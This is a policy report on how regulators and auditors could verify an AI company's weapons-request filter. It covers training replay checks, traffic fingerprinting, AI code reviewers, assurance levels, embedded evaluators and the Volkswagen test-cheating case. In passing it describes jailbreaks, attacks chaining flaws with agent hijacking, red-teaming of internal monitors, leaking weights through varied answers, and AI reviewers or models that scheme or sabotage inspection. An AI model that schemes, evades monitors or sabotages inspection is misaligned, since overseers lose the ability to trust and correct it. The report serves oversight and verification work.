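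To protect trade secrets, Shavit suggested re-running the segments on a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The inspectors would get only the results of the checks and hashes of the transcript. Scher and Thiergart call such equipment "a tall order" between rival countries. A regulator and a company in the same country should find it easier, because regulators in other industries can already require companies to hand over confidential information.

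Shavit's proposal left the problem of faked transcripts unsolved. A company that has broken the rules knows exactly how it trained the model and might use a lot of compute to invent an innocent transcript that ends in the same weights. Inspectors need tests that reject invented transcripts, but in 2023 none were provably reliable. Shavit suggested making the company commit to its data and settings before training, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will record. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) had described a similar idea, in which the developer commits to the training data through a tree of hashes and the verifier later chooses which batches to check.

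### What later tests found

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed less compute-intensive ways to test a transcript. They found that a language model briefly predicts the data it has just trained on better than similar data it hasn't seen. If the company claims to have used certain data just before saving a copy of the model, that copy should show this effect. Checking 1% of the data this way would take about 1.3% of the original training compute, or about 27 hours on the example company's own cluster.

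In experiments on small models, the largest with a billion weights, the tests detected invented copies and transcripts combined from two runs. They could also detect when a developer had left out even a small part of the declared data. This matters for refusal training, where a company might claim to have used safety examples that it skipped.

Undeclared additions are harder to detect, because inspectors can't test for data they don't know about. Re-running a segment exposes them only if inspectors choose the right one. An unusually large change in the weights can point to that segment. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest addition to a few segments and can't yet find backdoors.

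The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts at a task, because nobody knows the training data in advance. Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach models to refuse harmful requests, so the method can't check some of the training that an inspector of safeguards most wants to check.

*Hawkeye* (2026) points out that an honest re-run of a segment may give a slightly different result, so a simple comparison isn't enough. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. An inspector can allow a small difference, as *OVIG* (2026) does when comparing gradients, the adjustments that training calculates for the weights. But any tolerance leaves some room for undeclared changes.

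The alternative is to make training exactly repeatable, as a reproducible build does for a program. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did this in *Open-1B* for a model with 1.6 billion weights. They fixed the order of the data and of the additions in every sum, so that anyone can repeat any step of the main training on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same numbers. Many volunteers could divide up the steps and check the whole run. The team works for Gensyn, which makes the software. Part of the software is proprietary, so an inspector would have to trust that part or examine it separately.

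Donaghy and colleagues report that exact repeatability made training take about five times as much computing time. At that rate, the example company's run would take 435 days instead of 87. No company would willingly accept that delay, but refusal training usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, so making only that stage repeatable would add at most about 4% to the total computing time.

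Repeating the refusal training would also take the inspector little compute. If the company used a billion tokens, the training would take 6 × 10²⁰ operations by the usual formula, which 32 H100s could do in about 13 hours. The inspector could then repeat the whole stage rather than a sample, as long as the company had recorded everything needed, including the model's own attempts if the training used reinforcement learning.

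*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested a similar check on fine-tuning. The developer seals its records with hashes before the auditor chooses which steps to repeat. In their experiments, 2,100 repeated steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights matched exactly. However, if five of 200 steps have been altered, an auditor who checks ten at random has only a 23% chance of choosing at least one of them.

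They tried to improve these odds by concentrating on steps that looked unusual in the developer's own records. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the developer had changed how fast the model learned. It increased audit time by 38% in a test where the developer had skipped steps, because the skipped steps didn't look unusual. An inspector who suspects that a company skipped part of its refusal training would do better to choose steps at random or repeat them all.

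*ReplayAudit* requires the auditor to see the model and the data. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) is designed for companies that want to keep their models secret. It uses hashes to check that nobody has altered the records, then repeats selected calculations inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. Ansari considers scale the central limitation of such hardware, because the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips. Repeating only small pieces of a run avoids much of this problem. *OVIG* cites evidence that protected hardware still has weaknesses, so it shouldn't be the only safeguard against a false result.

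Even a perfect match proves only that the company trained the model as declared. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude declared harmful data from their method's scope. If the company's refusal examples cover nerve agents but not biological weapons, every step could match while the model answers questions about anthrax. Someone also has to examine the data and test the finished model.

### Recording a cluster's traffic

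A company could give inspectors an accurate transcript of its declared training and still use the same chips for undeclared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre, which would make it hard for the company to get the results of that work out.

A device on the cables would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the company kept the original data. The inspector could later pick some of the hashes, and the company would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would repeat the declared computation. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random picks would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them, however much traffic there was.

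Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the device, so the design does not require either side to trust a processor that the other controls. It splits the light in the optical cables so that the company can see every hash the inspector receives and check that nothing else leaves with it. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs.

The records could also help inspectors check the weapons filter, because they would include customers' requests and the answers they received. Random sampling would work poorly for this. If one request in 100,000 concerned weapons, a sample of 3,200 would have only about a 3% chance of including even one. A program in the secure facility would have to search all the traffic for dangerous requests and check the answers. The company would therefore have to store every customer's conversations, which creates a serious privacy risk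 even if no inspector reads them.

Nobody has yet demonstrated the device in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100,000. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* argues that existing network equipment already does similar work at full speed and that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Inspectors would also have to make sure no other outside connection existed.

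The largest remaining gap is in the model's answers, which can vary slightly for legitimate reasons and could therefore carry hidden information. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would narrow the gap, so this proposal, like training transcripts, depends on progress on repeatability.

### Letting an AI review the code

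*Verifying Restrictions* proposes an AI reviewer that could read the two million lines of changing code, a task that the methods for checking training don't solve. It could possibly cover experiment logs and research documents too. The reviewer would tell human inspectors only what concerns compliance. At the example company, it might report that requests from an internal staff tool reach the model without passing through the filter, and reveal nothing else about how the product works.

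An AI reviewer would protect confidentiality better than a human inspector, who can't forget the code and may later work for a competitor. A company could run the AI reviewer on its own premises and delete the reviewer's working notes after each review. The protection would be incomplete, because a company that disputed a finding would probably have to show a person the relevant lines, but this would still reveal much less than showing someone all the code.

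The reviewer could also read every change on the day a programmer makes it. At ten tokens a line, two million lines come to 20 million tokens. A model the size of the example company's needs about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations to read them once, which would take one H100 about three hours at the speed assumed for training. A thorough review would take many passes but would still cost far less than four years of a person's work.

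One of the two difficulties listed in the proposal is confirming that every review takes place, since the company might leave out part of its code or add a change after the review. To address this, the reviewer can sign the hash of each version it has read. The inspector can then compile that version independently and compare the result with the file the company uses, as with any reproducible build. This covers the code that reaches customers, but not experiments that the company never submits for review.

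Training code could be checked at the cluster. *Verifying Restrictions* suggests that developers submit all their code for training on monitored chips to inspectors, who could review it automatically. Shavit mentions a stricter arrangement in which chips run only code that a trusted server has checked and signed, much as iPhones run only signed apps. Nobody could then run unreviewed code on those chips, but a server error could stop the company's work, and whoever controlled the server would have considerable power over the company.

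The other difficulty is trusting the reviewing AI. It must be good at finding violations, resist manipulation and not try to sabotage the inspection. Manipulation is a particular concern because the company writes everything the reviewer reads, including the comments in the code. Scher and Thiergart warned that checks by a mutually trusted AI would need favourable developments in the technology.

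An inspector can measure how well the AI reviewer detects violations by planting known ones in copies of the code. If the reviewer finds all of 59 independent violations, the inspector can conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of violations of that kind. This result doesn't apply to violations designed to deceive that particular reviewer. Using two reviewers from different developers would make deception harder, although they may share weaknesses if their developers trained them on similar data.

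The choice of AI reviewer also raises a conflict of interest. The companies that build the most capable reviewers are among those that inspectors most need to check, so a regulator might have to use one company's AI to inspect that company or its competitor. The regulator could avoid this dependence by running an open-weight model itself. Such a model would be some months behind the best closed models, but it would probably be good enough to find a disconnected filter.

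## Auditing the company and testing its model

An inspector who has read the example company's code may know that every request should pass through the filter, but not how the staff treat it. The sales team might be able to switch it off for an important customer, and perhaps nobody reads its logs. To find out, the inspector needs an audit, a structured examination by an independent party with access to non-public information. An audit covers the people and decisions around a safeguard as well as the software.

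*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of such audits for companies that develop the most capable models. It warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about one part of it. An auditor could test the example company's website thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and never learn that one large customer uses a special version without the filter. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models, so they have first-hand experience of the practice but would also gain from a larger market for audits.

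### An audit from start to finish

The auditor and the company first agree on the scope. For the filter duty, the scope should cover every route to every model over the past year, including tools that only employees use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list in the report whatever they left out and why, and to be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected.

An access agreement then sets out what the auditor may see and publish, how to store the material and who settles disputes. The example company might provide test accounts, a copy of the model with the filter switched off, the filter's logs and the records of each software release. If it refused to show the settings for its business interface without giving a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

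In the document review, the auditor compares the company's rules with its records. Suppose the rules require a filter test before every release, and the company skipped the test for four of last year's 40 releases. If the auditor reads ten release files chosen at random, the chance that all four are among the 30 unread files is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30.

Reading 20 files would reduce this to about 5%. With so few files, the auditor might as well read them all and save sampling for larger collections, such as the logs.

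Staff interviews can uncover things that nobody wrote down. For example, the auditor might separately ask a manager and an engineer who works nights what happens when the filter slows the service. If the manager says the service stops, but the engineer says he turns the filter off until morning, the auditor has found a serious fault.

If the company has five routes to its model and the auditor spreads 299 test requests evenly over them, each route gets about 60. If the filter catches them all, the result would support only the claim that it misses fewer than 5% of weapons requests on any one route. To support the 1% claim for each route, the auditor needs 299 requests per route, or 1,495 in total. The auditor should repeat some of these requests from ordinary customer accounts, since the company may provide a different version for the audit from the one customers use.

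The company then sees the draft findings and can correct errors. If the auditor reports that a staff tool bypasses the filter, the company might prove that it shut the tool down before the period under review, and the auditor would remove the finding. If the company argues instead that the gap is unimportant because only 50 people use the tool, the auditor can keep the finding and print the reply beside it. Brundage and colleagues recommend arbitration for any remaining disputes, so that the company can't delay the report by arguing.

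In May 2026, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, gave readers an unusually clear view of this stage by publishing two versions of its review of part of a risk report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The updated version anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and an appendix covered the differences between the two reviews (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence and that METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

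Finally, the auditor writes a full report for the company's board and, where the law requires it, the regulator. The public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. Brundage and colleagues propose that this summary give at least the audit's scope, its conclusions and the level of assurance, meaning how much confidence the conclusions deserve.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels describe how thorough an audit is, not how safe the company is, so an audit at a high AAL could conclude with high confidence that a safeguard does not work. The last column applies the levels to the example company.

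| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What a good result would mean for the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Requests to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | No glaring fault in the product tested |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Partial view of the model's workings; samples of logs and training data; incident records; interviews in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The filter works on the main routes, and staff follow the rules in the cases sampled |
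| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights; any system, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No significant route lacks the filter, and the auditor would notice if that changed |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced visits and several independent teams | Only that nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | The same, even if the company is working hard to deceive the auditors |

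At AAL-1, an auditor can catch careless mistakes but would probably miss a deliberate lie. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some industries would not call such a brief examination an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly and checks that the model tested is the one in use. AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties and might be needed for an agreement between the United States and China.

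In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for all frontier developers. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and expected it to be possible by the middle of the year. They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible but might become so in early and late 2027, respectively, if large investments began soon.

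Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000–600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. For a company with annual revenue of €1 billion, an AAL-2 audit would cost roughly 0.1% of that. AAL-1 is cheaper, but it covers a single system, while the example company's duty covers all its traffic. A regulator therefore needs at least AAL-2 to find out whether the company fulfils that duty.

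### What each kind of access can find

The three main kinds of access suit different failures.

| Failure | Public interface | Model's weights | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public product has no filter | Likely to find it | Can't find it | Likely to find it |
| The filter misses many weapons requests | Likely to find it with enough tests | Only with the filter's own weights | May find it in the company's test results |
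| The model answers weapons questions if the filter fails | Rarely, because the filter hides it | Likely to find it | May find it in training and test records |
| A staff tool bypasses the filter | Can't find it | Can't find it | Likely to find it |
| Nobody acts on warnings in the logs | Can't find it | Can't find it | Likely to find it |

Testing through the public interface can be fast. The commentary *Claude 4 you safety and alignment* reports that the testing organisation FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak in six hours when Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against biological weapons in 2025. A similar test of the example company's filter would be a quick first step. Finding a jailbreak would prove that the filter can be bypassed, but not finding one in six hours would be only weak evidence that it is secure.

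Testers who combine expertise in ordinary software and in AI models can find problems that someone examining only one of them could easily dismiss. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI had early access and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time.

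The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deeper access when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It received internal policies, versions of the model with some protections removed, and the model's chain of thought, which is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, AISI submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with retraining, engineering changes and stricter enforcement. Removing one protection lets a tester see how well the others work without it. But these results don't prove that deeper access finds more faults, since AISI and CAISI were looking for different things.

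An auditor with access to the weights can run more tests, such as studying the pattern of activity behind refusals or fine-tuning the model to see how easily its refusals disappear. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, only the team without the weights and training data failed to find the model's hidden aim. However, Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators of commercial frontier models had rarely, if ever, seen the models' internals. The case for such access therefore depends mostly on research experiments.

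Even with ordinary access, evaluators told to expect one model may get a weaker one when the service is busy, or find that the company has updated the model halfway through the tests. Others may run out of time because they can send so few requests an hour. The example company's access agreement should therefore fix the model version and set a generous limit on requests.

An auditor with access to the organisation can find faults in systems that no customer can reach. METR's *Updates* lists two such tests from 2026, both of systems that companies use to monitor the AI agents they run internally. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and also found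 several. Since one or two people found weaknesses in these systems in three weeks, a careful auditor could probably find some in the example company's logging.

### Evaluators inside the company

An audit can miss problems that arise after it ends. Regulators in some other industries solve this by keeping inspectors on site. The American nuclear regulator has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the 1970s, and plant owners must give them office space and the same access as regular employees. Bank regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Brundage and colleagues cite both as models for the higher assurance levels.

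On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an Indian Express article citing unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

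Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to as long as it doesn't reveal the deleted text.

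Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. It has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. That chapter would be among the most relevant to a duty like the example company's, so it is unfortunate that its reviewer has the weakest publication rights. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding those rights after the review.

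OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes and analyses the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR proposed.
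- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Such a rule could matter in any audit. At the example company, the auditor would need to get the company's confirmation or find the switch-off in the logs before publishing the night engineer's remark.

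The blogger welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The engagements are brief, the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also regard the agreements as a retreat. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase that supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September.

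Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what the two companies promised, but it also differs from the precedents. Nuclear inspectors work for the government and have access by law, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement, under terms the company helped write. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. His argument is strong for an audit of the whole company but matters less for a narrow duty, since six people could examine the example company's filter in great detail.

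### Has practice moved beyond AAL-1?

Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. According to METR (2025), Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for the review. Later assessments have gone further. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models. But the assessment lasted only one month, less than the several months AAL-2 requires.

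The METR team at Anthropic probably has broad enough access for AAL-2, and in some respects for AAL-3. It does not meet the full AAL-3 standard, which requires several accredited auditors and complete access to every model. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, but Apollo is investigating one type of risk rather than the company's practices as a whole.

Companies are therefore now willing to grant access beyond AAL-1, but auditors may not yet have completed any work beyond that level. As of early November 2026, METR's own list includes reviews of single chapters, tests of monitoring systems and evaluations of models, but no audit of a whole company. The later work does not contradict the judgement that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are out of reach for now, since even the most open company withholds some of what those levels require.

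### Who pays and who chooses

If the example company hires its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting it. A rule that payment must not depend on the result doesn't remove this reason, because the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10–15% of an auditor's fees. This threshold would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are few frontier companies, and even an auditor with five equally large clients gets 20% of its fees from each.

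Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an evaluator illustrates the concern about evaluators' independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

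METR avoids the problem of fees by taking none. METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies have provided access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. In six months of 2026, METR raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources, so its finances could withstand the loss of a company's goodwill. But it would lose access to the company's next model, which it needs for its work.

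Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by the regulator or a levy on the industry could pay instead. They don't recommend one of these options over the others because there is little evidence about which works best. A levy of 0.1% on the example company's revenue would raise €1 million a year, roughly the price of one AAL-2 audit. But changing who pays would achieve little if the company still chose the auditor. Where the law requires an audit, the regulator should choose the auditor, or at least draw up a short list and pick from it at random.

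They also propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company, and that people who move between auditors and AI companies wait before working on audits of their former employer. A strict waiting rule could exclude many of the best-qualified people, so recent employees might still help with a narrow technical task under someone else's direction.

### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. If 300 of them worked in teams of six and each audit took four months, they could complete about 150 audits a year, provided they did nothing else. That would be enough for the leading companies but not for thousands of small developers.

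Accreditation could help more people enter the field without lowering standards. Under the proposal, auditors would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then specialise in subjects such as biosecurity or information security. University researchers already have many of the necessary skills and could work on audits part-time. A lead auditor would take responsibility for the result, so an accounting firm could run an audit and hire specialists to test the filter.

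Somebody must also check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would set standards, inspect completed audits and withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work. It could also have a second team repeat part of an audit with the same access. If the two teams reached opposite conclusions from the same evidence about the filter, customers and regulators would have good reason to distrust both.

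### Trade secrets and unseen systems

Companies fear that an auditor might carry their secrets to a competitor, especially since the few qualified evaluators often work with several companies. Measures under discussion in October 2026 included having employees observe embedded evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Observation would protect a company's secrets but could discourage its employees from speaking openly in interviews.

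Separating information within the auditor's own organisation is a better solution. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a small internal group may see. But METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

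An auditor could also run tests inside protected hardware, which would hide the test questions from the company and the model's weights from the auditor. Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. Until it works at full scale, the example company could let auditors read sensitive files on its premises, using its computers.

Secrecy can also keep whole systems out of an audit. Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and may run them with fewer safeguards. The *Frontier Risk Report* was a step towards including such models. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each company a private report, and companies could decide which of their confidential evidence METR published but had no editorial control. METR stated in the public version that the companies had redacted nothing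 important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. An auditor could make the same statement about the example company, so that readers would know whether the redactions mattered.

### When an audit becomes a checklist

A company that knows exactly what the auditor will check can prepare for those items and neglect the rest. For example, it might tune its filter to the 299 questions in last year's test. The auditor should write new questions each time, keep them secret and forbid the company to train on them. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own methods and measures instead of only confirming results the company selected.

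A fixed procedure is still useful because it lets a regulator compare companies and makes it harder for an auditor to skip awkward steps. The auditor could spend most of the time on standard checks, such as the coverage of each route, and the rest on whatever looks suspicious. Neither kind of check would reliably expose a company that sets out to deceive. Financial audits have a weak record of detecting fraud, even though accountants have had far longer to develop their methods.

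### The case against mandatory audits

Some critics think the science is too immature for the law to depend on. In July 2025, AISI said that many tests for "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, told Transformer in *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the field was "in disarray". If the law required companies to pass such tests, a badly designed test could block a harmless product or approve a dangerous one. This is a good argument against requiring tests for scheming now, but a much weaker one against testing a weapons filter, because the auditor can count how many requests from a defined class get through.

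Auditors also need a standard to audit against. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing laws generally require companies to have a safety policy but place few demands on its content. A mandatory audit could then reward a company with a vague policy and penalise one that made ambitious promises. Before requiring audits, the legislator should state the required safeguard precisely, as in the example company's four claims about its filter.

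A mandate could also create demand for audits faster than qualified auditors can meet it. Companies would have to buy audits from whoever was available, and some auditors would rush through as many as possible. The resulting certificates might be worse than having none if customers trusted them. A law that granted companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for a superficial audit would be worse still, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

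Cost is a further objection. The example company could afford an AAL-1 audit, but one would probably bankrupt the three-person firm that adapts an open model for a shop. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might abandon products rather than pay, and that even larger companies might find the higher levels too burdensome.

Supporters of a mandate reply that voluntary audits attract the companies that least need them, because a careful developer spends money and time on an audit that a careless competitor can skip. Recent experience partly supports this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted outside evaluators without a law requiring it, so voluntary arrangements can achieve something. But both companies negotiated over what evaluators could publish, and OpenAI settled on terms that its own former researchers consider inadequate.

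Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments begin by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy, especially for health and defence. This would increase the supply of auditors but would not cover developers who don't sell to governments. For a specific duty such as the weapons filter, a regulator could reasonably go further and require audits of large developers now, starting with AAL-1 and moving to AAL-2 as more auditors qualify. Small firms that make no risky changes to a model could instead submit the results of their own refusal tests, and would face an audit only if those results or a complaint raised concerns.

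## Checking that the audited safeguard stays in use

An audit describes one version of a system at one time. The example company makes 40 releases a year, or about one every nine days. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Reuel and colleagues list how to verify systems that change among the field's open problems.

### How the running system comes to differ

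Most differences between the audited safeguard and the one in use have innocent causes. The company might replace the main model with one that words its answers in ways the filter handles badly. It might retrain the filter to block fewer harmless requests without noticing that the filter now misses more of the dangerous ones. An engineer might loosen the filter during a busy week and forget to tighten it again.

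Customers can sometimes change the settings too. Ansari's *Beyond Training* compares how four large providers filter their models' output. Google's Vertex AI lets customers choose among five blocking thresholds in each of four categories of harm, although some filters, including the one for child sexual abuse material, are fixed. Amazon sells a configurable filter as a paid extra. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that customers' own programs have to call, while Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers. An auditor who tests only the default settings learns little about how the filter works for customers who have chosen looser ones. A law that requires the example company to screen all traffic should therefore also limit how far customers can loosen the filter.

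An important customer might also have a separate copy of the model that doesn't receive updates to the filter. The company's own employees may use versions with no filter. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how companies use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research and development.

Finally, a company can deliberately make its product behave better in a test than in use. The standard example comes from the car industry.

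### The Volkswagen case

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful air pollutants. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the engineers realised they couldn't meet the limits with an engine that would attract enough buyers, and decided to use software to cheat the emissions test.

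Regulators tested cars by running them through a published pattern of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. Volkswagen's software detected the pattern and switched the car to a mode that met the emission limits. On the road, the software greatly reduced the emission controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal amount of nitrogen oxides.

In 2012, parts of some Volkswagen cars began to fail. Engineers suspected that the test mode was straining the exhaust system, so in 2014 they changed the software to start in road mode and switch to test mode only when it recognised a test. They also made it use the angle of the steering wheel to help recognise tests. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars through an update and told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions.

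The researchers who exposed the cheating were not looking for it. According to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre that tested the cars, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, written for the ICCT, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third met the limit except on hilly rural roads. Yet the first two passed the standard test in a state laboratory, and none of the three had shown a fault code beforehand. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that those two were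 Volkswagens.

Volkswagen did not admit the cheating for well over a year. Employees answered regulators' increasingly specific questions with data that pointed to innocent technical faults. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the company then disclosed a second set of engine settings, intended to run only during certification tests. The table combines CAFEE's timeline with dates from the Department of Justice and from *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a summary by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

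| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Model years 2009–2016 | Volkswagen sells about 590,000 diesel vehicles with the software in the United States |
| March–May 2013 | The university team tests three cars |
| May 2014 | The team submits its final report |
| December 2014 | Volkswagen gives notice of a voluntary recall |
| 3 September 2015 | Volkswagen engineers admit the cheating to California's regulator |
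| 18 September 2015 | The EPA issues a notice of violation for cars with 2-litre engines |
| 2 November 2015 | The EPA issues another for 3-litre engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit |
| June and December 2016 | Volkswagen agrees to civil settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion |
| January 2017 | Volkswagen agrees to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $2.8 billion in criminal and $1.5 billion in civil penalties |

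These American settlements and penalties total about $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 per vehicle. One of the felonies was obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents. Volkswagen also accepted three years' probation and an independent monitor, and prosecutors charged six executives and employees. Related cases have continued for more than a decade, and in October 2026 a German court declared the company's 2021 settlement with the former head of Audi invalid, according to ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026).

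The regulators also changed their methods. Within a week of its first notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen for such software. According to EPA's *Volkswagen Violations*, the agency and its Californian and Canadian partners set out to test all current light diesel vehicles. Volkswagen had to test its own cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the company.

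### Which lessons carry over

Researchers found what years of official tests had missed by measuring three cars in ordinary use with portable equipment. An inspector should also test the weapons filter in ordinary use, and should vary the questions, because software could recognise a fixed set as easily as it recognised the published speed pattern. The inspector should test updates too, even those the company describes as repairs.

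A difference between test and use doesn't prove that anyone cheated. The ICCT notes that diesel vehicles also emit more on the road because of engine settings, broken equipment, poor maintenance, tampering by owners and badly designed tests. A filter could do worse in use because customers write in languages that the test didn't cover.

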